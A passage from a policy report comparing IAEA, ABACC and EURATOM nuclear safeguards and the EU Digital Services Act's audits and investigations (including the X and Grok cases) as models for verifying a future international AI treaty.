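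This argument has some merit, but the two countries' history gives reason for doubt, because each told the other about its enrichment work only after it had learned to enrich uranium. Regular inspections, which had not yet begun then, would make such secrecy harder today. But Argentine inspectors would still visit only the places on ABACC's list, unless suspicion was already strong enough to justify a special inspection.

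South Korea's experience is another argument for the Additional Protocol. The country had carried out enrichment and plutonium experiments without reporting them to the IAEA. It disclosed them while preparing its first declarations under the protocol, which had taken effect there in February 2004. Rauf notes that in November the IAEA called the failure to report them a matter of serious concern. The experiments were small, but years of ordinary inspections had not detected them. A neighbour's inspectors would have had the same difficulty if they had been limited to declared material.

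Jonas and colleagues conclude that ABACC doesn't give other countries the assurance they expect, and that only the IAEA can, if it has all its tools. ABACC gives good evidence about what the two countries have declared and some indirect confidence about the rest.

### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine that will carry conventional torpedoes. The NPT doesn't prohibit this, but the submarine creates a problem for inspectors because its fuel will spend long periods at sea inside a reactor whose design is secret.

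Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows "special procedures" for material used to propel vehicles, "including submarines and prototypes". The state must notify the IAEA through ABACC, and must make clear that the use breaks no earlier commitment and that the material will not go into weapons. It then makes an arrangement with the IAEA that sets out, as far as possible, when the special procedures apply. The ordinary rules apply again as soon as the material returns to any other nuclear activity. Throughout, the IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material.

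The same article limits the arrangement to matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. The arrangement must not involve approval of the activity or classified knowledge about it. The IAEA still wants to be able to conclude credibly that nobody has diverted the fuel. It could check a sealed container of fuel before installation and check the spent fuel afterwards, but checking the fuel in the years in between is difficult.

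Rauf calls this a "loophole". Under the equivalent provision for Australia and South Korea, safeguards don't apply to the fuel while it is in military use, and he argues that inspectors would lose track of material they had previously monitored. He considers Brazil's article essentially the same in scope.

Brazil sees its case differently. The Guadalajara agreement with Argentina describes propulsion as a peaceful application of nuclear energy, and Admiral Rabello calls the programme a peaceful use. Abreu de Moura (2024), a retired Brazilian naval officer, argues that Brazil has legitimized the programme in every commitment it has signed. The Quadripartite Agreement partly supports Brazil, because it covers all nuclear activities and provides different procedures for propulsion rather than exempting it. But if those procedures let inspectors see almost nothing for years, they will differ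 little in practice from an exemption.

The risk also depends on the fuel. Australia is to receive sealed reactors from the United States or Britain, with uranium enriched to at least 93%, which is suitable for weapons. Brazil plans to use uranium enriched to less than 20%, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in weapons. However, Brazil already enriches uranium, while Australia has promised not to. Australia's fuel would be more dangerous if diverted, but Brazil has more of the technology needed to use diverted fuel.

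Article 13 leaves the arrangement to Brazil and the IAEA and mentions ABACC only as the channel for Brazil's notice. In practice, ABACC also takes part in the technical talks, which the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes. Brazil asked to begin discussions in December 2021 and submitted a proposal in May 2022. In October and November that year, IAEA officials visited the relevant facilities and presented their own safeguards measures, designed to protect sensitive information. The three parties held four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024.

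The most visible progress has been on a prototype reactor that the Brazilian navy is building on land at Iperó. ABACC and the IAEA have been checking its design during construction, which is far easier than doing so once it is finished. With Brazil, they developed a procedure for these checks that doesn't expose secrets, and they tested it in September 2024. As at Resende, ABACC helped work out what inspectors have to see and what they don't.

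The talks have also shown how the lack of an Additional Protocol in Brazil limits what the IAEA can learn. When news reports in March 2024 suggested that France would continue to help with the submarine, the IAEA asked France for information, because France has reporting duties under its own protocol. France replied that it had been cooperating on the conventional parts since 2008. The IAEA was using a supplier's obligations to learn about a Brazilian programme, which works only if there is a foreign supplier with a protocol.

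Some people at the IAEA have suggested the Additional Protocol as a solution to the submarine problem, according to Correio Braziliense, but the admiral rejects it. In November 2025 Japan noted that technical talks between Brazil and the IAEA had accelerated, but also called a safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol "the current verification standard" (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント*, 2025).

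By November 2026 no country had concluded an arrangement for naval fuel, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, and Brazil and Australia were still negotiating. Rauf reports that Brazil's talks had made more initial progress than Australia's, but that other IAEA members still lacked a clear picture of the planned procedures.

Those members also disagree about who should decide how the IAEA monitors submarine fuel. When the board discussed South Korea's submarine plan in November 2026, China objected to leaving the matter to technical talks between the IAEA's staff and Seoul, and wanted the board and all member states to settle it. The United States replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate (Cho, *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards*). Australia, which has its own interest in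 the matter, had taken a similar position during the board's discussion of Brazil. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, opposed "parallel processes" that might expose technical work to political pressure.

The IAEA's director general has promised to send Brazil's finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action", which could mean approving it or only taking note of it. China's argument has some merit, because the first arrangement will set a precedent for everyone. But if every member had to agree, any one of them could block a rival's submarine for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

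Brazil still has time to reach an arrangement for its submarine. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that the submarine is 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The prototype reactor will need an arrangement sooner, because Article 13 also covers prototypes. In March 2026 Admiral Rabello hoped to have the reactor running within five years, so the more important deadline would be about 2031.

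### When ABACC helps and when it becomes an argument

ABACC has been most useful where the IAEA already had a right to inspect but needed a way to do it without learning secrets. At Resende and at the prototype reactor, ABACC brought procedures that Brazil had already accepted and inspectors who knew the technology. Both sides also had reason to want a solution, since Brazil wanted to run its plants without a confrontation at the IAEA's board and the IAEA needed enough access to reach a conclusion.

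The Additional Protocol is different because it would give the IAEA new rights, which ABACC can't grant on its members' behalf. A common procedure for cameras doesn't help if the governments object to the inspections themselves. They can then cite ABACC's good record as a reason to leave things as they are. The suppliers' rule made that argument somewhat stronger by removing one practical reason to sign the protocol.

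Brazil would still have its complaints about disarmament, cost and military secrets without ABACC, and EURATOM's members accepted the protocol while keeping their own regional inspectorate, so it would be unfair to blame ABACC for the refusal. But ABACC does give Argentina and Brazil a respectable alternative to point to. A global inspectorate that expects to need wider access later would do well to secure it in the original agreement, before states can cite a regional partner's success as a reason to refuse.

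## Regional organizations as parties to treaties

EURATOM and ABACC have both signed safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but neither is a party to the NPT. Their member states promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the two organizations promised only to help verify that the states comply. In other cases, a regional organization may join the main treaty, usually alongside its members and occasionally instead of them. It may also sign nothing and do some of the work for its members, which remain the only parties. The choice affects who votes, who is responsible for a breach and what happens to inspections when a state leaves the organization.

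### Signing only the verification agreement

The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States", and doesn't mention organizations. The 1973 agreement between EURATOM, seven of its member states and the IAEA therefore gives the states and EURATOM different obligations. In Article 1, the states undertake to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. EURATOM undertakes only to cooperate with the IAEA and supply it with information.

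EURATOM still had to sign the agreement because its members had given it powers that the IAEA would depend on. The agreement's preamble, as published by the IAEA, refers to regulatory, executive and judicial powers that the common institutions "exercise in their own right". West Germany could promise to let IAEA inspectors into its plants, but it couldn't order EURATOM's inspectors to share their working papers.

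Signing also gave EURATOM a veto over amendments, which need its agreement as well as that of the IAEA and the states. ABACC has the same right under the Quadripartite Agreement (IAEA, *Accord du 13 décembre 1991 entre la République argentine*, 1994). The members largely control both bodies, so neither is likely to block a change that all its members want. But the IAEA has one more party to persuade when it wants to amend the terms.

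The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids this by admitting only states. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, deals with a national authority in each country. EU law controls exports of many chemicals that the convention restricts, so the EU implements part of the convention without being a party to it. If an EU export rule were too weak, each member state would be responsible for it, even one that had argued for a stricter rule.

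### Joining beside the members

Many newer treaties have a clause that allows a "regional economic integration organization" to join. The 1992 UN climate convention, a typical example, defines this as an organization that sovereign states of a region have set up, that has competence (the legal power to act) over the treaty's subject, and that has authority to join. In practice, these clauses mostly serve the EU.

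When a regional organization and its members both join a treaty, the other parties don't want the region to gain an extra vote. Under the climate convention, the organization has one vote for each member that is a party, but it can vote only if none of those members does. If only 20 of the EU's 27 states had joined, either the EU would cast 20 votes or those states would cast one each.

Other parties also need to know whom to deal with on each subject. Many treaties therefore require the organization to make a declaration of competence, stating which parts of the treaty fall within its powers. PortNews' *EU approval brings Beijing ship-sale convention into force on 15 December* (2026) describes a recent declaration for a UN convention on court-ordered sales of ships. The EU declared competence over two articles, on notice of a sale and on which courts may hear a challenge to it, but only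 as far as these affect existing EU rules, and the member states keep competence over the rest.

Such a declaration can be wrong. When EURATOM was preparing to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1998, the EU's Council of Ministers declared that EURATOM was competent only for radiation protection and emergency information. The Commission challenged this in the European Court of Justice. As NEI Magazine reported, the Court found that EURATOM's competence also covered the safety, siting and operation of installations. In 2002 it annulled part of the declaration, which other governments had been given as an accurate account. The EU's own institutions disagreed for four years about who was responsible for reactor safety, so an outside inspectorate is unlikely to be able to work it out from the treaties.

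### Ruling 1/78

The legal basis for EURATOM's place in such treaties comes from a dispute over protecting nuclear material from theft. In the late 1970s, while governments were negotiating the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material at the IAEA, Belgium asked the European Court of Justice whether EURATOM's members could join without EURATOM. The Court addressed the question in its *Ruling on Participation of European Community Members in Convention* (1979).

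The draft posed a problem in Europe, where the powers it covered were divided between EURATOM and its member states. EURATOM already had powers over safeguards and the supply of nuclear fuel, and under its treaty it formally owned the Community's plutonium and enriched uranium. But the draft also required parties to prosecute or extradite thieves, which only states could do.

A law report of the European Court of Justice case *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978) describes the general question as whether the power to legislate inside the Community brings a parallel power to conclude treaties. On 14 November 1978 the Court ruled largely in EURATOM's favour. The member states could join the convention only if EURATOM also became a party for the matters within its own powers. Otherwise they could have accepted treaty obligations that only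 EURATOM could carry out, or that conflicted with its rules.

After the ruling, Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament that the Community would have to be associated with its members in accepting the convention, though its exact role was still undecided (Hansard's *HC Deb 17 January 1979 vol 960 cc748-9W* (1979)). A month earlier, another minister had reassured members of Parliament that the ruling didn't affect the NPT, because the new convention dealt with a subject the NPT didn't cover (Hansard's *HC Deb 11 December 1978 vol 960 c90W* (1978)).

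The finished convention lets a regional organization join if it has competence over the convention's subject. Within that competence, it has the same rights and duties as a state. It must name its members and the articles that don't apply to it, and it gets no vote in addition to its members' votes. By December 2007, the parties were EURATOM and 128 states, including every EU member (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 19 December 2007*, 2007).

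Governments later agreed to extend the convention from international transport to material in use, storage or transport within a country, as EU Monitor explains. The amendment reached much further into the daily running of nuclear plants, where EURATOM's inspectors already worked. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 10 July 2007* (2007), which approved EURATOM's accession to the amended text, still cited the 1978 ruling.

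The Court also held that the Community didn't have to explain the exact division of powers to other parties. It only had to tell them that a division existed, because the details were an internal matter and could change. This is reasonable from inside Europe, where new legislation keeps changing the division, but much less satisfactory for an outside country, which may not know whether to complain to Brussels or to a national capital. A declaration of competence resolves that uncertainty only while it remains accurate.

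### Who answers for a breach

The 1973 safeguards agreement does not list who is responsible for what. In urgent cases, Article 18 allows the IAEA's board to call on EURATOM or a state, "in so far as either Party is individually concerned", to take an action the board decides is essential to verify that nobody has diverted material.

Some cases are easy to assign. The board would call on EURATOM if EURATOM stopped sending its monthly reports, and on a government that kept an IAEA inspector out of the country. But suppose the operator of the imaginary fuel plant has falsified its shipping records and EURATOM's inspectors failed to notice. EURATOM was responsible for checking the accounts, while the state had promised to accept safeguards on all the material in its territory. The board could reasonably turn to both, and Article 18 doesn't specify which of them must act if each holds the other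 responsible.

Article 19 covers the more serious situation in which the IAEA can no longer verify that nobody has diverted material. Before the board acts, it must give EURATOM or the state, whichever is concerned, "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The parties can take most other disputes to arbitration, where EURATOM and the states choose their two arbitrators together. Article 19 findings are excluded, so the parties can't delay the board by arguing before a tribunal about who was at fault.

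The board's next steps would mainly affect the state. The board can report the case to the UN Security Council, and the IAEA can suspend a member's rights. EURATOM is not a member of the UN or the IAEA, so it has no seat or vote to lose. A state could therefore suffer for a failure by inspectors it doesn't command.

Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA's board can call on ABACC as well as a state to take urgent action, but Article 15 gives only the state concerned the chance to reassure the board. ABACC can be required to act, but Argentina or Brazil has to answer when verification fails. This arrangement suits an agency that the two governments control and that can't punish operators. It would suit EURATOM less well, because a German minister, for example, has no authority over its inspectors.

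The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a better rule for mixed cases. Any party may ask an organization and its members which of them is responsible for a specific matter. If they don't reply within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they are jointly and severally liable, so the other party can hold any one of them responsible for the whole breach. This gives the organization and its members a reason to settle the question among themselves, and the other party doesn't have to study the organization's constitution. A global AI agreement with regional parties would benefit from copying this rule.

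### When a state leaves the region

The Quadripartite Agreement remains in force only as long as Argentina and Brazil both belong to ABACC's Common System. If Brazil withdrew from the Guadalajara agreement, Argentina would lose its safeguards agreement too. The NPT would still require both countries to accept IAEA safeguards, but they would need a new agreement that set out how. Their older agreements for particular plants, which the Quadripartite Agreement suspended, would be only a partial substitute.

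The advantage of this arrangement is that neither country can quietly leave the regional system and keep its international arrangements. The drawback is that a quarrel between the two neighbours could interrupt the legal basis for the IAEA's inspections when other countries most wanted them.

The EURATOM-IAEA agreement lasts as long as the states are parties to the NPT. Its provisions on accession and duration cover states that join EURATOM but not a state that leaves. Such a state would still have promised to accept safeguards, but EURATOM would have lost its authority over the state's plants.

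Britain is the only country to have left EURATOM. It gave notice in March 2017, in the same letter that announced its departure from the EU. EURATOM's inspectors had checked Britain's civilian plants since 1973, and the IAEA inspected some of them under an agreement among Britain, EURATOM and the agency. Britain had an experienced nuclear safety regulator but no inspectorate ready to take over this work.

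In June 2018 Parliament passed a Nuclear Safeguards Act, which made the Office for Nuclear Regulation responsible for safeguards. Britain signed a new voluntary-offer agreement and a new Additional Protocol with the IAEA the same month. EURATOM's agreements with supplier countries would also stop covering Britain, so during 2018 Britain concluded its own with the United States, Canada and Australia. The regulator also had to recruit and train inspectors and build a computer system for the accounts that operators had been sending to Luxembourg.

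The British system took over at the end of 2020, three years and nine months after the notice. This was later than planned because the EU and Britain had agreed on a transition period. The regulator had expected to meet the IAEA's requirements on the first day, but not EURATOM's more demanding standards, if Britain left in March 2019 without a transition period.

Much of the cost therefore came from staff and duplicated institutions, since Britain now had to maintain alone what it had shared. Britain was also a fairly easy case because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it had no duty under the NPT to accept IAEA inspections. A gap in inspections would have been embarrassing and damaging to trade, but not a breach of that treaty. Germany, as a non-nuclear-weapon state, does have that duty, so a gap there would be a breach.

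If a country left the EU but stayed in a global AI agreement, the global inspectorate could deal directly with its government and companies until a national regulator was ready. The agreement would need to give the inspectorate the legal right to do so from the beginning, because negotiating access after a departure could take years.

### The EU joins an AI treaty alone

The EU is already trying out a different form of membership for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

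The EU signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on the first day it was open for signature. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's governments approved the convention in April, and the EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

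The EU did so in place of its member states. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) argues that the convention covers much of the same ground as the AI Act and other EU law. Joining it could therefore affect those common rules, which gives the EU the exclusive power to conclude it. Ruling 1/78 used the same kind of reasoning, from powers inside Europe to powers abroad, but required EURATOM to join a different convention alongside its members.

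Responsibility is simple under this arrangement because the EU alone answers to the other parties, but voting is more complicated. An organization usually gets one vote for each of its members that is a party, which would give the EU no votes because none of its members is a party. The convention leaves voting to rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within a year of its entry into force, and the EU wants those rules to give it 27 votes.

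The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. With only five parties, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. Even if all 21 current signatories ratified, it would hold 27 of 47, or 57%. Because the rules need consensus, any other party could refuse to give the EU 27 votes. The EU would respond by letting its member states join as well, each with its own vote, so a refusal might not change the numbers much. It would mainly bring 27 governments back into a treaty that the EU had meant to join alone.

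None of this has happened yet, because the convention isn't in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed the EU as the only signatory that had ratified. The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, but China has not.

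The convention also wouldn't give the EU much practice in international verification. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties, first within two years and then periodically. The convention creates no inspectorate. It also excludes research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it would not cover most training runs, which an agreement on computing power would particularly need to check.

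### What the EU cannot promise

The convention excludes national defence and doesn't require parties to apply it to AI that protects their national security. The EU could hardly have joined alone without these exceptions, because its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The Council's decision also instructs the Commission not to discuss national security uses of AI at meetings of the parties.

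The same exceptions would be hard to defend in a global agreement on the most powerful AI. If a limit on training applied to companies but not to defence ministries, a government could move a forbidden training run into a military data center. To close that route in France, France itself would have to join the agreement, because the EU has no power to make that commitment on its behalf.

We can therefore infer fairly little about the EU's place in a stricter treaty from its membership of the Council of Europe convention. Under the decision, the EU and its members should assess the division of powers separately for each future AI agreement. The EU might again claim the right to join alone if a treaty covered only commercial models, but the member states would have to be parties if it also covered military computing.

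The 1973 EURATOM agreement is the better model for the second case. The states would accept the limits for everything on their territory, and the EU would sign the verification agreement because it has powers over the companies. The drawback of this arrangement is that computing power is much harder than plutonium to assign to civilian or military use. France can place a batch of material outside civilian safeguards and record the decision. But a data center can run a commercial model in the morning and a defence ministry's model on the same chips in the afternoon, so responsibility for answering an inspector's question could pass from the EU to France within the day. The inspector would have to find out which of them was responsible unless a rule held both liable until they agreed on an answer.

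## The Digital Services Act: audits and technical inspection of platforms

An inspector who knows which authority to ask still has to get into a company's computer systems and understand them. The EU first tried to do this centrally on a large scale with social networks, online shops and search engines. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires these services to act on reports of illegal content and to limit certain harms to users. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" services, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces those rules itself, while national authorities supervise most of the rest.

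Recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what each user sees, most need examining. They are private, they change often, and their effects depend partly on how people use them.

### From self-assessment to access to algorithms

Supervision starts with the company's own risk assessment, much as nuclear safeguards start with the operator's records. Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess every year how its service could spread illegal content, distort elections or harm minors, among other "systemic risks". It must also do this before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request (provision quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023).

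The first risk assessments contained little that companies hadn't already published in their policies and terms of service, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. But the Commission can later use even a thin report as evidence against the company. In December 2026 it reached a preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, partly because the risk had barely changed across Meta's first four annual reports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*.

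Article 37 adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The Commission can also investigate for itself, with four main powers:

- Article 67 lets it request information. A company has to answer if the Commission makes the request by formal decision.
- Article 68 lets it interview anyone who consents.
- Article 69 lets it enter company premises, copy records, seal rooms and demand explanations of algorithms and data handling.
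- Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts to help examine them.

Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover for refusing an inspection or supplying false information, and up to 6% for breaching the Act's main duties. It can therefore fit the penalty to the breach much more closely than under the EURATOM treaty, which does not provide for fines.

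### What researchers can see

Article 40 gives access to researchers who are independent of both the company and the Commission. Eligible researchers can obtain data that is already public on a platform. Under rules the Commission adopted in July 2025, researchers at recognized institutions can also apply for non-public data, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact by staff of the audit firm KPMG.

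Companies usually supply the public data through a research interface, and a researcher can't tell from the interface alone what is missing. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe a way to check in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the accounts received, and then requested the same posts through the companies' research interfaces. This resembles comparing a nuclear shipper's records with what the receiver weighed.

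Instagram's interface left out 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate for political posts was roughly double. TikTok's interface also supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that a browser receives. The missing fields were mostly ones that showed TikTok's own decisions, such as moderation labels and signs that it had reduced a post's reach.

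Researchers would therefore still get an incomplete picture even if a company approved every application promptly and free of charge. Bekavac and Palmieri want "publicly accessible" to cover everything a platform recommends to users. Platforms object that this would threaten privacy. This is a reasonable concern to some extent for ordinary people with few followers, but safeguards on how researchers store and use the data could address much of it.

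### ECAT, the Commission's technical staff

The Commission can order a company to explain an algorithm, but it needs experts to check whether the explanation is true. It created the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in 2022 to provide them. ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and works closely with the department that enforces the DSA. It is based in Seville, with staff in Brussels and in Ispra, Italy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022). Its team includes data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and lawyers, according to an announcement of its 2023 launch from EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

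ECAT's staff read companies' risk assessments and audits, run technical tests on algorithms and help with inspections, according to Digital Watch's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* and the centre itself. Suppose they want to know whether a video feed keeps showing diet videos to people who no longer want them. They could set up 40 accounts that watch the same videos, and have 20 of them press "not interested" whenever a diet video appears. If diet videos then make up 28% of the feed for those 20 accounts and 30% for the others, the button does very little. The staff can run this test without access to the code, but to find out why the button has so little effect, they would need documents or code showing how much weight the system gives to each signal.

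In November 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that TikTok's measures didn't do enough to reduce repetitive content and that the algorithm gave viewing time more weight than users' express choices. It suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. These findings are much more specific than a complaint that the feed is harmful, although TikTok can still contest them.

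It is hard to say how much of this was the work of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT). ECAT describes its role in general terms, without giving its staff numbers or listing the investigations it has contributed to. Its part in the cases against X is equally unclear. EURATOM, by contrast, has published how many inspectors it had and how many inspections they made.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

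Platforms choose and pay their auditors. The DSA includes rules to limit the conflict of interest this creates. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But a platform can still drop an auditor it dislikes, whereas a nuclear operator has no say in which inspector EURATOM sends.

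The auditor must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", a term that *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) discusses. In auditing, this means high but not absolute confidence. The auditor's opinion on each platform is positive, positive with comments or negative, and the last two must come with recommendations.

Auditors have published two full rounds, and a third was appearing at the end of 2026. KPMG (2026) and Compact give the results:

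| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published reports | 19 | 21 |
| Negative overall | 18 | 19 |
| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Nearly every platform failed overall because a negative conclusion on a single obligation is enough to fail, and Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations. The percentages are more informative, but they give keeping documents on file the same weight as assessing risks to elections.

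KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls the change a steady improvement. Some of the change may well be improvement, since companies had a year to act on recommendations. But the second round covered more platforms, and auditors in both rounds declined to reach a conclusion on some of the most important obligations.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists those omissions as the first of five shortcomings. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, because the Commission was investigating compliance with them. EY argued that it lacked enough evidence for an opinion because the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence. An industry group of audit firms had recommended this approach. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows it and that outside scrutiny matters most where regulators already suspect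 a breach. He is probably right, because any audit could miss evidence that someone else holds. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel also found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and its audit report on Facebook made the company responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires Facebook to handle certain complaints without undue delay, which Facebook defined as 72 hours. Such an audit shows whether a company meets its own standard, which may be easy to meet. There was little sign of broad practical testing, and the auditors mostly checked whether companies had followed a procedure for assessing risks rather than whether they had found the right risks.

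The first-round audits were weakest on algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring", saying that algorithms may be biased or work inconsistently. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Possible bias and inconsistency are reasons to examine an algorithm closely, and the DSA requires auditors to have the skills to do so. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which studied all 19 first-round reports, also found significant problems in how auditors verified the data that platforms publish about themselves.

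The consulting firm FTI, which audited X, reached conclusions even on duties under investigation, and it was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found, for example, that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

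X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU rules require rotation. But the firm that criticized X lost it as a client, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The Commission could solve part of the problem by telling auditors that an investigation doesn't justify staying silent. According to Albert, the Commission hadn't formally addressed the question as of December 2025.

### The case against X

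The Commission designated X as a very large platform in April 2023 and opened formal proceedings on 18 December that year. In July 2024 it sent X preliminary findings, which it said drew on internal company documents, interviews with experts and cooperation with national authorities. In January 2025 it asked for more documents on the recommender system, ordered X to keep records of future changes to it, and requested access to some of X's commercial data interfaces.

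On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, gives the three grounds. The blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, misled users about whether X had verified an account. X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate. X had also obstructed researchers' access to public data, and this obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine. The decision came almost exactly two years after the case opened and did not address the harder questions about illegal content and the recommender system.

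Outsiders could observe much of what the Commission punished. Anyone can buy a checkmark or search the advertising archive, and rejected researchers can show their correspondence. The decision therefore provides little evidence of whether the Commission can examine an algorithm that a company wants to hide.

X then had to propose how it would correct the faults with advertising and research data. The DSA's advisory board of national regulators found the plan's audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026 after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit and fully carry out any recommendations. This is stricter than the yearly audits, whose recommendations X had declined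 to follow. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the data researchers receive with what users see. Without that comparison, X could pass the audit with only an application form and a revised contract.

The six months will end more than three years after the case opened. X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support that challenge and accused the Commission of regulatory overreach against American companies. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

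The American government is trying to protect a company from European inspection under the DSA, whereas it wanted EURATOM's inspectors to watch American nuclear fuel.

### Grok: a feature that X's reports left out

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, used it to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images showed the sexual abuse of children.

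On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether it submitted the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended its 2023 investigation of X's recommender system.

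None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. If she is right, the failure began when X decided what to report on, before anyone looked at Grok's code. EURATOM had a similar problem with the undeclared installation in Madrid, but anyone who used X could see Grok.

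The Grok case still had no outcome in early December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. Vergnolle asks what the Commission can achieve against disinformation or addictive design if it can't enforce the law when the content is so clearly illegal. The question is fair, but the illegality of the images doesn't settle the case, because the Commission has to prove that X failed to assess or reduce the risk, and probably also that X's duties covered Grok.

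### Slow cases about visible services

By early December 2026 the Commission had opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but had fined only three companies: X, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). The Commission has answered complaints about its slowness by saying that its decisions have to survive in court and that it would rather improve the services than collect fines. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports both the tally and the Commission's answer.

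Some cases support that answer. In November 2026 Meta made binding commitments to let users report illegal content within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Still, the commitments came two years and seven months after the case opened.

The Commission can move faster when it threatens to suspend a feature. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok had launched the app without first submitting a risk assessment. It suspended the rewards within days and permanently withdrew them from the EU that August. The rewards were easy to give up, unlike the recommender system, which TikTok's main service depends on.

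Two years is a long time by the standards of nuclear inspection, where inspectors may have only days to detect a diversion. But whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" under the DSA is a legal judgment, and companies can argue about it for years. If a treaty limited the computing power used to train an AI model, an inspector would mainly have to establish how much was used. That leaves less to interpret, but the figure would be too low if the company left out a data center.

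The Commission has had little practice at finding such omissions. Platforms have to show their product to millions of people, so users, journalists and researchers can notice a problem and tell the regulator where to look, but they cannot observe a training run inside a data center.

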